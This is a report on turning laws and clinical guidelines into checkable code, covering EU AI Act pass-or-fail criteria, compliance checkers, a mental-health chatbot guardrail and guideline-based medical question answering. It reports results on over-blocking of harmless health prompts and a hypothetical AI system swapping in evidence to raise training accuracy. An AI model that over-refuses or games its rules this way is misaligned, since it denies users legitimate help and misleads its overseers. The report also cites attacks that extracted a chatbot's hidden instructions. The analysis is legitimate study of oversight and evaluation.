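The usual answer is that code does not need legal authority. In *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020), the legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes argues that a coded version of a law would breach the separation of powers if it deprived courts of the power to decide for themselves, which would make it invalid in Australia. A coded version that served only as a non-binding example would avoid this problem, because the rule prevails wherever the two conflict. Barnes also sees some support for using code as an aid to routine administration.

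This answers the constitutional objection, but few people take an official decision to court, so an "aid" that an agency applies to everyone in effect decides most cases. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme did not encode a statute, but it showed how many cases one bad assumption can affect. The scheme compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with an average of their annual earnings. John Zeleznikow, another contributor to the same collection, gives the example of a graphic designer who had no work for nine months and then earned A$12,000 in three. Averaging assigns her about A$460 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and so produces a debt.

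The Australian government began sending demands in December 2016 and left it to recipients to show that they owed nothing. Three years later, it conceded that the method was invalid. By 2020 it faced refunding more than 400,000 debts, worth about A$550 million.

Code without legal authority can also leave people unprotected when they rely on it. In the same collection, Louis de Koker describes a letter that the Australian Taxation Office produced from a computer template in 2014. In it, the office told a taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, that a payment of about A$839,000 would settle his debt, including interest. He paid on time, and the office then claimed roughly A$335,000 more in interest. The majority of the Federal Court accepted that the letter naturally read as a waiver, but held that there was no decision to waive the interest because no official had made one. De Koker recommends that an agency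 formally take responsibility for errors in its coded rules before it uses them.

Hart describes an older arrangement that avoids much of the difficulty. A legislature requires "safe systems" of work, then empowers an administrative body to specify what counts as safe in each industry, perhaps after an inquiry where interested parties can argue their case. Penalties need not apply until the body has done so. An engineer who encodes the body's figures is applying a decision by people with the authority to make it, and anyone who disagrees knows whose decision to challenge. The AI Act assigns part of this work to standards bodies.

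## Turning EU AI Act duties into pass-or-fail tests

The standards bodies are late in publishing technical standards for the AI Act, so an engineer who wants to test a system against Articles 9 to 15 has to choose the pass-or-fail thresholds. Each article includes some requirements that a program can check and others that a person has to judge. The table shows one way to divide them, devised for this report. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system.

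| Article | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | The provider set thresholds before testing, and the system met them | Whether the thresholds suit the system's purpose and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | A record exists of an examination for bias | Whether the examination was adequate and the data are representative |
| 11, technical documentation | Every required item is on file and predates the sale | Whether the file demonstrates compliance |
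| 12, record-keeping | The system records events automatically | Whether it records every event relevant to risk |
| 13, information for deployers | The instructions contain each required item | Whether deployers can interpret the output and use it properly |
| 14, human oversight | The stop button halts the system | Whether people can oversee it effectively |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measured accuracy matches the declared figure | Whether the level is appropriate |

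Article 9 comes closest to a numerical rule. It requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (as quoted on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9* page) that are appropriate to the system's purpose, but it does not set the thresholds. A program can compare the dates of the threshold and results files to catch a provider who chose the threshold after seeing the results, but this check would miss a very low threshold chosen in advance.

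The logging duty has a similar split. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events", which an inspector can confirm by opening a log file. But the logs must also cover events relevant to identifying situations where the system may present a risk, and someone has to know what can go wrong to notice that such an event is missing. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, an engineer can encode the log's minimum contents almost word for word, because the Act lists them: the period of each use, the database, the data that produced a match and the people who verified it.

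Human oversight is harder to test. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page forbids most deployers of remote biometric identification from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A constraint can require confirmation from two accounts, but it cannot establish that the second person looked at the images instead of approving whatever a colleague had approved. The article also calls for overseers to "remain aware" of the human tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but a log cannot record whether they do.

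Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Compliance depends on how a system compares with every other system the provider could have built, so testing that system alone can't show whether it complies.

Rewriting the duties for a particular product does not remove the words that call for judgement. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues used an AI model to turn the Act into requirements for two programs, based on the programs' documentation. Most of the five experts rated all 37 sampled requirements as correct and complete, but some noted that subjective wording left unclear how much a provider has to do and how to verify it.

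### Forty-three criteria in six modules

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) replaces that wording with 43 criteria that a generative AI system either passes or fails. The framework runs inside a deployment pipeline, the automated series of steps that new software goes through before and after release.

| Module | Criteria | Main articles | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | The supplier of the underlying model has published a summary of its training data |
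| Output Monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Answers do not differ by the user's apparent age or nationality |
| Oversight Hooks | 7 | 14 | The system waits for human approval before an irreversible action |
| Robustness Testing | 9 | 15 | The system withstands a large enough share of attacks |
| Risk Registry | 8 | 9 | New reference documents trigger a new assessment |
| Audit Logging | 7 | 12 | Any tampering with the logs is detectable |

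The document check in the Risk Registry addresses a weakness in one-off assessments. Paul and Nandy imagine a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Three weeks after the provider's assessment, the team rebuilds the document index, and the share of answers containing invented information rises from 4% to 9%. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", and the model has not changed, so nobody reassesses the chatbot.

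At each assessment, the framework stores a hash, a short code computed from the documents. If the current documents produce a different hash, the criterion fails until someone reassesses the system. The check is exact, but even correcting a comma changes the hash, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous update from a trivial one. The framework also requires automated tests within four hours of some changes and a human review within 48 hours of others. Article 9 requires a continuous process but specifies neither deadline.

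Paul and Nandy are open about making such choices. They require every threshold and proxy to be recorded with a justification, so that an assessor can dispute it. This is a clear improvement on setting a number in a script without explanation, although a documented choice can still be a poor one.

### The robustness threshold

For Article 15, the framework measures the share of test attacks that a system withstands. The minimum share is:

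threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the robustness the provider claims in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop below that baseline that the provider declares acceptable. The floor is a minimum for the whole field, taken from a published benchmark or, once one is available, a harmonised standard.

Suppose the floor is 85%, the provider claims 94%, and the system withstands 180 of 200 attacks, or 90%. These figures are invented.

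| Tolerance | Baseline − tolerance | Threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 91% | 91% | Fail |
| 5 points | 89% | 89% | Pass |
| 12 points | 82% | 85% | Pass |

The system is identical in every row. The Act does not specify whether a drop of three points or five is tolerable, so whether the system passes depends on the tolerance the provider chooses.

The baseline matters just as much. If the same provider had claimed only 90%, a tolerance of three points would give a threshold of 87% and the system would pass. The formula gives providers a reason to claim less, although a modest claim may put off customers. A demanding minimum would limit this problem. Harmonised standards might eventually supply one, but most were still working drafts in early 2026, according to *AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026).

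Chance also affects the result. With 200 attacks and a result of 90%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a new set of 200 equally difficult attacks could easily reverse the verdict under either of the two smaller tolerances. The criterion does not allow for this because it compares the measured rate directly with the threshold.

It also checks that the threshold is at least as high as the floor. If software computes the threshold from the formula, this check can never fail, because the formula takes the larger of the floor and another number. The check is useful only when someone enters the threshold by hand.

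Paul and Nandy applied the criterion to a working advisory chatbot. Attacks extracted its hidden instructions in 23% of attempts and got it to give prohibited advice in 8%. They count both results as failures but do not report the floor, the baseline or the tolerance. The 8% result fails only if the threshold was above 92%, so it would have passed under the 91% threshold in the table. The three inputs were meant to be declared because readers need them to dispute the verdict.

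### How many answers to review

The framework allows three kinds of human oversight. A person can approve an action beforehand, review it within a set time afterwards, or review only a sample of actions. The sample must be large enough to detect a deviation of a declared size with a declared confidence.

The chatbot gave 12,000 answers a day, and its operators reviewed 50 of them, about 0.4%. The sample was far too small to meet Paul and Nandy's criterion, which was to detect "a 5% quality deviation at 95% confidence". They do not state the required sample size, which depends heavily on what a 5% deviation means.

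One reading is that 5% of answers are faulty and reviewers want a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault. The chance that n randomly chosen answers are all sound is 0.95ⁿ, so they need:

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

The smallest sample that satisfies this is 59 answers. A sample of 50 gives a 92.3% chance, so on this reading the operators were only nine answers short.

Another reading is that the chatbot has a known fault rate and reviewers want to notice when that rate rises, which requires checking far more answers.

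| What the reviewers want to notice | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| At least one fault, if 5% of answers are faulty | 59 |
| A rise in the fault rate from 5% to 10% | About 290 |
| A rise from 5% to 6% | About 5,600 |
| A rise from 5% to 5.25% | About 84,000 |

All these numbers are the author's calculations. The ones for detecting a rise in the fault rate allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the rise. A "5% deviation" could mean a fault rate of 5%, an increase of five percentage points, or an increase of one twentieth, from 5% to 5.25%. Detecting the last would require people to review every answer the chatbot gives in a week.

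The share of answers reviewed is a poor guide to how much reviewers learn, because they can learn almost as much about a million answers as about 12,000 from a random sample of 59. The review period does matter. Reviewing 50 answers a day gives 350 in a week, which would be enough to notice a doubling of the fault rate, but only after a week of bad answers.

The figure of 59 also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they miss half, they need to check 119 answers. Whether a system is "effectively overseen" depends largely on whether people notice its mistakes, which a rule about sample size does not measure. A provider could measure this by planting known errors among the answers and counting how many the reviewers catch, but someone would then have to decide what catch rate is good enough.

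### Eight features in place of "bias"

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for possible biases. For a system that writes free text, Paul and Nandy use eight proxies.

| Feature of the answer | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Favourability of the advice | Positive or negative sentiment |
| Framing of risk | Ratio of words about caution to words about opportunity |
| Certainty | Frequency of words such as "may" and "might" |
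| Strength of the recommendation | Number of instructions |
| Difficulty of the language | School grade level needed to read it |
| Density of claims | Assertions per 100 tokens (words or parts of words) |
| Qualifications | Frequency of disclaimers and refusals |
| Use of figures | Number of explicit figures |

The test sends the same request many times, changing only one detail about the user, such as age, income, nationality or apparent gender. Statistical tests then compare eight features of the responses across the groups, with a correction for the higher risk of a false positive when running eight tests. The system passes if no feature differs significantly. When Paul and Nandy sent the chatbot 500 of these queries, three of the eight features varied with the user's details, most strongly the framing of risk and the strength of the recommendation.

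This is useful evidence, and nobody had tested the chatbot for bias before. But the criterion encodes the duty too loosely in some cases and too strictly in others. A chatbot could steer customers of one nationality towards a more expensive loan in the same tone, with the same number of figures and disclaimers, and still pass the test on all eight features. Conversely, a chatbot would fail if it gave an 80-year-old customer more cautious advice about long-term investments than a 30-year-old, even though a financial adviser has good reason to do so.

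The European Parliament and Council describe the legal duty differently in the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, as one concerning biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. None of the eight features records whether a difference has any of these effects. The criterion also tests the system's answers, which may well be the better way to protect people, but the duty in Article 10 is about the data used to train and test the system.

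The number of queries is another hidden choice. Suppose a chatbot adds a disclaimer to 20% of its answers for one group and 30% for another, and otherwise treats the two groups alike. By the author's calculation, with a 5% significance level shared across the eight features, the test would detect the difference about 6% of the time with 50 queries per group and about 82% of the time with 500. A provider who runs fewer queries is therefore more likely to pass, unless the criterion sets a minimum number.

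Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight features simplify the idea of bias and will miss whatever they do not measure.

### Agreement with a manual audit

Paul and Nandy compared the framework with audits that lawyers and engineers had done by hand. It found all eight problems that the auditors had confirmed in the chatbot, and all four in a program that writes marketing text. The chatbot audit took 18 hours instead of 72. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures that the framework had flagged, so most of the time saved was in collecting evidence.

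All eight of the chatbot's problems involved something that nobody had done or recorded. The operators had not logged a setting that affects how much its answers vary, had not tested for bias, and could not document the source of a third of the examples used to train the chatbot for its task. Programs are good at finding such omissions. Two audits can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether a tested system is robust enough, because that depends on the thresholds.

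The results for the marketing program show that the encoding can also be too strict. Paul and Nandy classify the program as limited-risk, so it must meet transparency duties but not Articles 9 to 15. One of its four problems, the lack of a machine-readable mark on generated text, does concern a transparency duty. The other three appear under Articles 10, 11 and 15, which bind only high-risk systems. Fixing them may be good practice, but the Act does not require it. The encoding still got a perfect score because the human auditors had listed the same problems.

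Paul and Nandy acknowledge that two systems are too few and that a "failure" is a gap measured against their own reading of the Act. They leave classification under Article 6 to lawyers. The framework also cannot show whether the auditors missed something, because their findings were the standard of comparison.

The paper's timetable is also out of date. It lists August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties, which have since been postponed. It describes three of its findings as triggering penalties, but two of them, missing oversight and missing continuous risk management, cannot lead to a penalty under the Act until those duties apply.

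### Checking that someone ran a test

An earlier project avoided thresholds almost entirely. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act's duties into 11 requirements and 48 parts, and assigns them 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control, which examines an organisation's processes and documents, or a test, which examines how a system behaves.

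Their tables list 53 controls and 13 tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls. One confirms that an operator can take over at any time, and another assesses whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. None of the seven measures how often operators notice that the system is wrong.

Even some of the activities labelled as tests check only whether testing took place. The one on red teaming, for example, is to examine whether anyone attacks the system to find its weaknesses, so a system that failed every attack could satisfy it. Such an activity therefore needs no threshold, unlike a criterion in Governance-as-Code, but passing it is little evidence that the system is robust.

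The mapping also adds duties. It draws on a UNESCO recommendation for some activities, including tracking energy use and appointing an independent ethics committee or officer. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues point out that the Act leaves environmental sustainability to voluntary codes of conduct. A provider that treated all 66 activities as pass-or-fail conditions would hold itself to more than the law requires. Buscemi and colleagues do not intend the mapping to be used this way. They describe it as a shared reference that others can adapt, and they expect different interpretations.

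The paper's own example shows how far an adaptation can move from the legal text. The example is a system at the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Article 14 calls for oversight while a system is in use, and the mapping turns this into a check of whether an operator can take control at any time during operation. According to the Scania entry, engineers and operators can override the system's decisions and relabel data "during development". This does not show that anyone can override it on the road. The project was still under way and the published table is only partial, so the gap may be in the description rather than the system. In either case, a yes-or-no record of the override would not have shown the gap.

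### Compliance checkers mostly classify

Small companies often turn to free online tools instead. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of them, most of which are questionnaires. Ten covered the prohibited practices in Article 5, and ten covered the high-risk classification in Article 6. Only four or five tools covered each of Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered none of those articles.

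Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to the evidence each article requires. A few questions can establish that a system screens job applicants, but checking its data governance or cybersecurity takes documents, logs and test results. This explanation is plausible, but some of the tools are meant only to classify systems, so their coverage does not show that the later articles are hard to encode. The two tools that analyse documents or model outputs showed the opposite pattern, covering most of Articles 9 to 15 but neither Article 5 nor Article 6.

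A questionnaire can also cover an article without assessing a system against it. The study ran the same six scenarios through eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, about 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". Some caution is appropriate when a tool lacks facts, but the reports often didn't separate missing facts from conditions in the law itself. Sentences with words such as "must" usually restated a duty without guidance on how to meet it.

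Classification was also unreliable. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban covers only its use by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot built on GPT-4o wrongly classified a system as prohibited. With the same prompt on GPT-5, the chatbot correctly classified that system as high-risk. Both models are now old, but a provider still needs to know which model version produced a classification.

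Tao and colleagues did not see any of the 12 tools check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a conclusion. A user who misunderstands "biometric identification" can therefore get a wrong result even if the tool's rules are correct.

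## Clinical judgement written as rules

Clinical guidelines look easier to encode than Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, because doctors write them to tell other doctors what to do for a particular kind of patient. Researchers have tried to turn them into programs since the early 1980s, but few of the results have reached everyday practice. Of two projects from late 2026, one had clinicians settle the rules themselves, and the other leaves the hard-to-encode parts of a guideline as text.

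### Why guidelines resist encoding

Many clinical recommendations are weaker than commands. *Flying blind?*, a 2025 review of guidelines on monitoring chronic diseases, sorted 103 recommendations from NICE, England's guideline body, by strength and found 89 "should", 14 "consider" and no "must". A German psoriasis guideline, *S3 Guideline for the treatment of psoriasis vulgaris, adapted from EuroGuiDerm*, explains that a weak recommendation means the writers believe most informed people would choose the treatment, but a substantial number would not. A formal constraint that represents this faithfully has to permit both choices, so it forbids almost nothing, and it loses the advice to discuss the decision with the patient.

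That conversation matters most when benefits and harms are close. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (2012) gives the example of radiation therapy for prostate cancer, which can cause incontinence. The risk may seem minor to a patient focused on the cancer and serious to one who cares more about quality of life than about living longer, and no program can look up which view a patient holds before someone asks.

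Other recommendations depend on undefined phrases such as "if clinically appropriate". In a sample of 1,275 recommendations from a US database, 31.6% contained no action that a clinician could carry out. Dutch family doctors followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35% of the time. But more precise wording is not always more accurate. Research supports cervical smears every one to three years without favouring one interval, so a rule encoded as "every 24 months" would wrongly fault a doctor who waits 36 months.

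A statement can be clear to doctors and still be impossible to code for a computer. Andrikyan and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, examined 3,999 statements about when a patient must not take a drug. They rated 26.8% as unclear to prescribers and 62.5% as impossible to code, including "clinically significant bleeding". The gap was widest for statements about the immune system, of which 4.9% were unclear and 92.7% could not be coded. Most of these presumably warn against allergy to the drug itself, which any doctor understands but the standard disease codes do not cover.

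Another problem is that most guidelines cover a single disease, while some patients have several. According to *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?*, one person in three has at least two long-term conditions. *Epidemiological strategies for adapting clinical practice guidelines* describes how Cynthia Boyd and colleagues combined the relevant guidelines for an imaginary 79-year-old woman in 2005. The resulting plan gave her 12 medications in 19 doses. An SMT solver might detect no problem with this plan, because the rules don't contradict each other. The objection to it is medical and doesn't appear in any single guideline.

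None of this is due to weak formal languages. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* describes a 2003 comparison of seven languages for clinical guidelines, which found that all seven could represent a guideline as a plan of actions over time. Yet *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* reports that such languages saw very little practical use, largely because they had no standard way to query patient records. Writing a guideline in a formal language also requires choices that the text leaves open. *Computer-interpretable guidelines* gives the example of a guideline that calls for a thyroid blood test and an ultrasound without specifying whether to do them together or one after the other.

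A working program may not change medical care much either. In *Effects of computerized guidelines for managing heart disease in primary care*, Tierney, Overhage and colleagues (2003) report a randomised trial of computer-generated care suggestions for 706 outpatients with heart disease. The suggestions improved neither adherence to guidelines nor patients' health. The doctors found the guidelines informative, but also constraining and unhelpful for decisions about individual patients. This is one old trial, and it can't show whether the suggestions were poor or the doctors ignored good ones.

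### Four checks on a chatbot's reply

In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) took on a much narrower task, building a guardrail for conversations about mental health. The guardrail is a filter that checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. The team drafted four checks from published guidelines, then two clinicians on the team, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, corrected and finalised them.

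| Check | A reply fails if |
|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The severity is "crisis" or the context is self-harm, and the reply does not contain 988 (the US crisis line) or 911 |
| Referral | The severity is moderate or higher, and the reply does not suggest a licensed professional |
| Medication | The reply names a medication and gives a dose or instructions for taking it |
| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply gives a numeric target or affirms the behaviour |

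If a reply fails only the referral check, the guardrail adds a line suggesting professional help. If it fails any other check, the guardrail replaces the reply with a standard message.

Any one of four crisis signals, such as an acute spike in distress, sets the severity to "crisis". Without a signal, severity is the higher of two grades, one for distress and one for difficulty in daily functioning, so two moderate grades give a moderate severity. The clinicians decided that such a combination should make the reply more supportive without raising the severity.

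The checks use sixteen facts, seven about the user's message and nine about the reply. A language model supplies fifteen of them by answering questions about the conversation, and a text search for 988 and 911 supplies the other. The rules then apply ordinary logic, so the same facts always produce the same verdict.

Sixteen facts are few enough to check every case. There are four yes-or-no crisis signals, two grades with four levels each, four contexts, three possibilities for crisis resources (none, unrecognised or recognised) and seven more yes-or-no facts about the reply:

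2⁴ × 4² × 4 × 3 × 2⁷ = 393,216

Lyu and colleagues ran the rules on all 393,216 combinations. Each produced exactly one outcome, and a reply passed exactly when no check failed. They also proved seven theorems with an SMT solver, including that severity is "crisis" exactly when a crisis signal is present and that two raised grades never add up to a higher one.

Most of these theorems follow almost immediately from the definitions, so a failed proof would have been surprising. They are more useful when someone edits the rules, because the solver can repeat the proofs in seconds and show whether the edit has undone something the clinicians decided.

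The proofs do not cover the hardest clinical distinction. Under the rules, "I can't take it anymore" is a crisis signal when the user is talking about life itself, but not when the user is talking about a breakup. The solver has only a single true-or-false variable for acute distress, so the language model has to tell the two cases apart.

The checks for some of the simpler facts are also crude. The text search would reject a reply that gave a British helpline, and it would accept "there's no need to call 911". A reply arguing that 1,200 calories a day is too low counts as giving a numeric target, a cautious reading that both clinicians chose to keep for now.

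### An ambiguity that became a clause

Before finalising the rules, the two clinicians separately marked which checks were relevant to each of 19 messages. They agreed least about crisis resources, with a kappa of 0.513. This was partly because the draft rule on harm to oneself did not specify whether it included self-injury without any intention to die, a gap exposed by one message about self-injury.

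One of the clinicians settled the question in writing. A reply in a self-harm context must include a crisis resource, but disordered eating alone does not require one. The condition for failing the check changed from

crisis ∧ ¬recognised resource

to

(crisis ∨ self-harm context) ∧ ¬recognised resource

The exception for disordered eating became one of the seven theorems, under which the check never fails in that context below the crisis level. Anyone can now see what the clinicians decided and where it applies, which is an advantage over a rater's unwritten judgement.

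The new clause did not make the clinicians agree. Of the 94 messages they both marked, they differed on crisis resources in 14, giving a kappa of 0.589. They differed on at least one mark in 52 messages, and for those the final label was the more experienced clinician's. The formula is exact, but where the clinicians disagreed, it records the judgement of only one of them.

The clause's effect also depends on the facts it receives. Lyu and colleagues tested the guardrail on 294 conversations. With the language model's original answers, the clause changed five outcomes, all from pass to block. After they reworded the model's questions, the clause changed 42.

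### Rules against an AI judge

As an alternative, Lyu and colleagues gave the same rules to Llama 3.3, the model that also supplied the facts, and asked it for a verdict directly. This AI judge and the guardrail reached the same outcome in only 104 of the 294 conversations (35.4%).

In many of the others, the judge misapplied a plain rule. Sixty-five replies already contained 988 or 911, and the judge failed 55 of them for lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model directly whether a recognised resource was present, it answered yes for 54 of those 55. The guardrail cannot make this mistake, because a text search determines whether a resource is present. The judge did not have the search result, so the comparison was not quite equal.

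The judge raised fewer false alarms than the guardrail. Clinicians found no crisis-resource failure in 81 of the conversations they labelled, but the guardrail reported one in 39 of these (48.1%) and the judge in 23 (28.4%). Each missed two of the 13 real failures, too few cases for a comparison. In 50 conversations chosen as plainly harmless, the guardrail blocked 22 replies and the judge four.

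Llama 3.3 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better in both roles, so the experiment is more informative about where errors arise. When the guardrail blocks a harmless reply, a developer can see which check failed and which facts caused the failure. This record does not show whether the facts are true, and nobody has tested whether such a record helps an independent auditor find mistakes.

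### The price of treating unknown facts as dangerous

A single message often leaves a fact unclear. The guardrail then defaults to the more dangerous value, treating an unclear crisis signal as present, unclear distress as high, and an unclear context as self-harm. The developers, not the clinicians, chose this policy.

Lyu and colleagues measured unnecessary blocking on 500 other prompts from a benchmark for excessive refusals. These were health questions that sound risky but that most of a panel of safety models had classified as harmless. The share of blocked replies rose from 6.0% to 16.0% after the team revised the rules and reworded the questions it put to the language model. Because the team had stored the model's answers, it could change one part at a time.

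| Questions to the model | Rules | Unknown facts count as | Replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Dangerous | 30 (6.0%) |
| Old | New | Dangerous | 29 to 31 (one outcome changed) |
| New | Old | Dangerous | 74 (14.8%) |
| New | New | Dangerous | 80 (16.0%) |
| New | New | Not a trigger | 24 (4.8%) |

Rewording the questions under the old rules added 44 blocked replies, and the new rules then added six, for a total increase of 50. If unknown facts no longer counted as dangerous, 56 of the final 80 blocks would disappear. Those 56 overlap with the 44 because the reworded questions added most of their blocks through this caution policy.

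The cause was the clinicians' narrower definition of acute distress, which was meant to reduce false alarms. It did so on their own labelled messages, where the share of messages without a relevant crisis that the model correctly left alone rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, although the share of messages with one that it caught fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. But on the benchmark, the model left acute distress undetermined in 56 conversations, some of which had previously received a plain "no". The policy treated all 56 as crises, and the guardrail blocked the replies.

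Much more often, caution had the milder effect of adding a referral line. The guardrail added one to 364 of the 500 replies, in 359 cases because the model had not determined the level of distress or impairment. Only 56 replies passed unchanged, but 471 would have passed if unknown facts had not counted as triggers. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a person would have required 431 human reviews.

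The instructions do not specify whether no mention of distress means "none" or "unknown". Many of the referral lines may come from this omission, so adding a sentence to the instructions might fix part of the problem. Nobody has tested this yet.

The policy explains little about the false alarms in the earlier comparison. Dropping it would have changed only two of those 294 outcomes, so the model had probably given definite answers that were too alarming. The policy cannot correct such answers because it applies only to unknown facts.

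Lyu and colleagues showed the two clinicians the measured drawbacks of maximum caution and offered three options. Both chose to keep maximum caution, which was also the default if they gave no answer. There is no evidence yet on whether this policy catches any crisis that the alternatives would miss. Lyu and colleagues do not consider the guardrail ready for use.

### Keeping "unknown" as an answer

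*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, a medical question-answering system that gives every condition one of four values: entailed, contradicted, both (the evidence conflicts) or unknown. VerClin can therefore leave a condition unknown, whereas the British Nationality Act program treated whatever it could not prove as false, and the chatbot guardrail treats whatever it cannot determine as dangerous.

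A language model first turns each guideline into triggers, the conditions under which it applies, and exclusions, the conditions that rule it out. Triggers can be strong, moderate or weak. When a trigger joins several conditions with "and", it is contradicted if any condition is contradicted. If none is contradicted but the evidence on at least one conflicts, the result is "both". If every condition is entailed, the trigger is entailed. In all other cases it is unknown.

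Fan and colleagues illustrate the system with a 52-year-old man who has had chest tightness for four days, mostly on exertion, and is slightly short of breath. His first troponin test, which detects damage to the heart muscle, is normal. He has just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore left calf. He asks whether he can go home if his tests "look okay".

A model that focuses on the most likely explanation could take the normal troponin result as reassuring and suggest discharge. But the flight and the sore calf point to a possible clot in the lung, and the normal result does not contradict either. The results below cover some conditions, using a selection and trigger chosen for this report because the paper does not print its rules for this case.

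| Condition | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recent long journey | Entailed | The 13-hour flight |
| Shortness of breath | Entailed | He reports it |
| Calf soreness | Entailed | He reports it |
| Calf swelling | Unknown | Nobody mentions it |
| Fainting | Contradicted | He denies it |

Suppose a guideline on lung clots has this trigger:

long journey ∧ shortness of breath ∧ (calf soreness ∨ calf swelling)

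Soreness alone entails the bracketed part, so the guideline matches. If the trigger required swelling, its value would be unknown, and VerClin would leave the guideline unresolved instead of dismissing it. In the paper's example, guidance on the heart and guidance on lung clots both match, so the advice is to complete urgent checks for both before discharge. Fan and colleagues present the case as an illustration of the method, not a test result.

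Exclusions are handled less cautiously, because an exclusion overrides a trigger only if it is proved. If a guideline recommends a drug except for patients with a certain allergy, and nobody has mentioned allergies, the guideline still matches. AI models acting as specialists then review each match, but their review may not catch the missing allergy information.

VerClin lists serious guidance early in the material from which a language model writes the answer. It calculates each guideline's position as:

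position = 1 + priority rank + trigger rank

Priority runs from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), and trigger strength from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). Fan and colleagues write that higher-priority guidance comes first regardless of trigger strength, but the formula does not guarantee this. High-priority guidance with a weak trigger gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and medium-priority guidance with a strong trigger gets 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the medium-priority guidance comes first.

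### Conditions left as text

When a condition does not fit VerClin's vocabulary of people, findings, times and measurements, VerClin keeps it as a sentence instead of forcing it into an overly broad formula. If the condition could affect whether a guideline applies, a language model reads the case and assigns the condition one of the four values, quoting its evidence. The logic then runs again with the new value.

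Without these judgements, VerClin's score on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' conversations with chatbots, fell from 74.20 to 65.56. Removing part of the structured vocabulary alone raised the score by 0.54 points. On this benchmark, at least, the system gained more from a model's reading of conditions than from representing them formally with that part of the vocabulary.

The main comparison was with retrieval, in which the answering model simply receives the five most relevant guideline texts.

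| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med (reasoning and safety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 37.64 | 41.17 | 79.62 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

Retrieval and VerClin tied overall on LLMEval-Med, but retrieval scored slightly higher on medical reasoning (88.24 to 86.27) and VerClin slightly higher on safety and ethics (94.50 to 92.66).

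VerClin's "guidelines" came from the benchmarks' own material, including the grading rubrics. Fan and colleagues excluded the test cases when they took rubrics from the ordinary HealthBench, and the retrieval system had the same texts. But they also corrected VerClin's rules by studying its failures on the same benchmarks they then reported. Without those corrections, VerClin scored 69.45 on HealthBench Professional, slightly below the retrieval system. Its advantage on that benchmark may therefore come mostly from fitting the rules to the test, as Fan and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling the results "fitted benchmark performance".

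The formal part also ends before the patient's final answer is written. A language model writes that answer with instructions to include the accepted guidance, but no program checks whether it does. Lyu and colleagues instead apply their rules to the finished reply and can block it.

### Limits on the kind of evidence

A clinical rule can give good results for a bad reason. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (Bouzinier, Trifonov and colleagues, 2026) proposes constraints on the evidence that a rule may use. It works with rules that pick out potentially harmful genetic variants from the millions in a person's genome.

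Experts first classify every data field by its purpose, its field of knowledge, its biological scale and the method that produced it. Whoever writes a rule then declares what kind of evidence the rule should use, and a program checks the declaration before anyone runs the rule. Bouzinier and colleagues call these declarations meta-predicates, meaning predicates about predicates.

Suppose a rule selects genetic variants that a medical database lists as disease-causing, and its author has declared that it relies on clinical evidence. An AI system then replaces the database entry with a computer prediction of damage because this improves accuracy on its training data. The revised rule fails the check because a prediction is not clinical evidence.

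The check is weaker than it sounds. It requires only that each declaration match at least one field in the rule:

for every declaration m, there is a field v in the rule such that v is of kind m

| The rule selects a variant if | Declared evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The database lists it as disease-causing | Clinical | Passes |
| A program predicts damage | Clinical | Fails |
| Either of these is true | Clinical | Passes |

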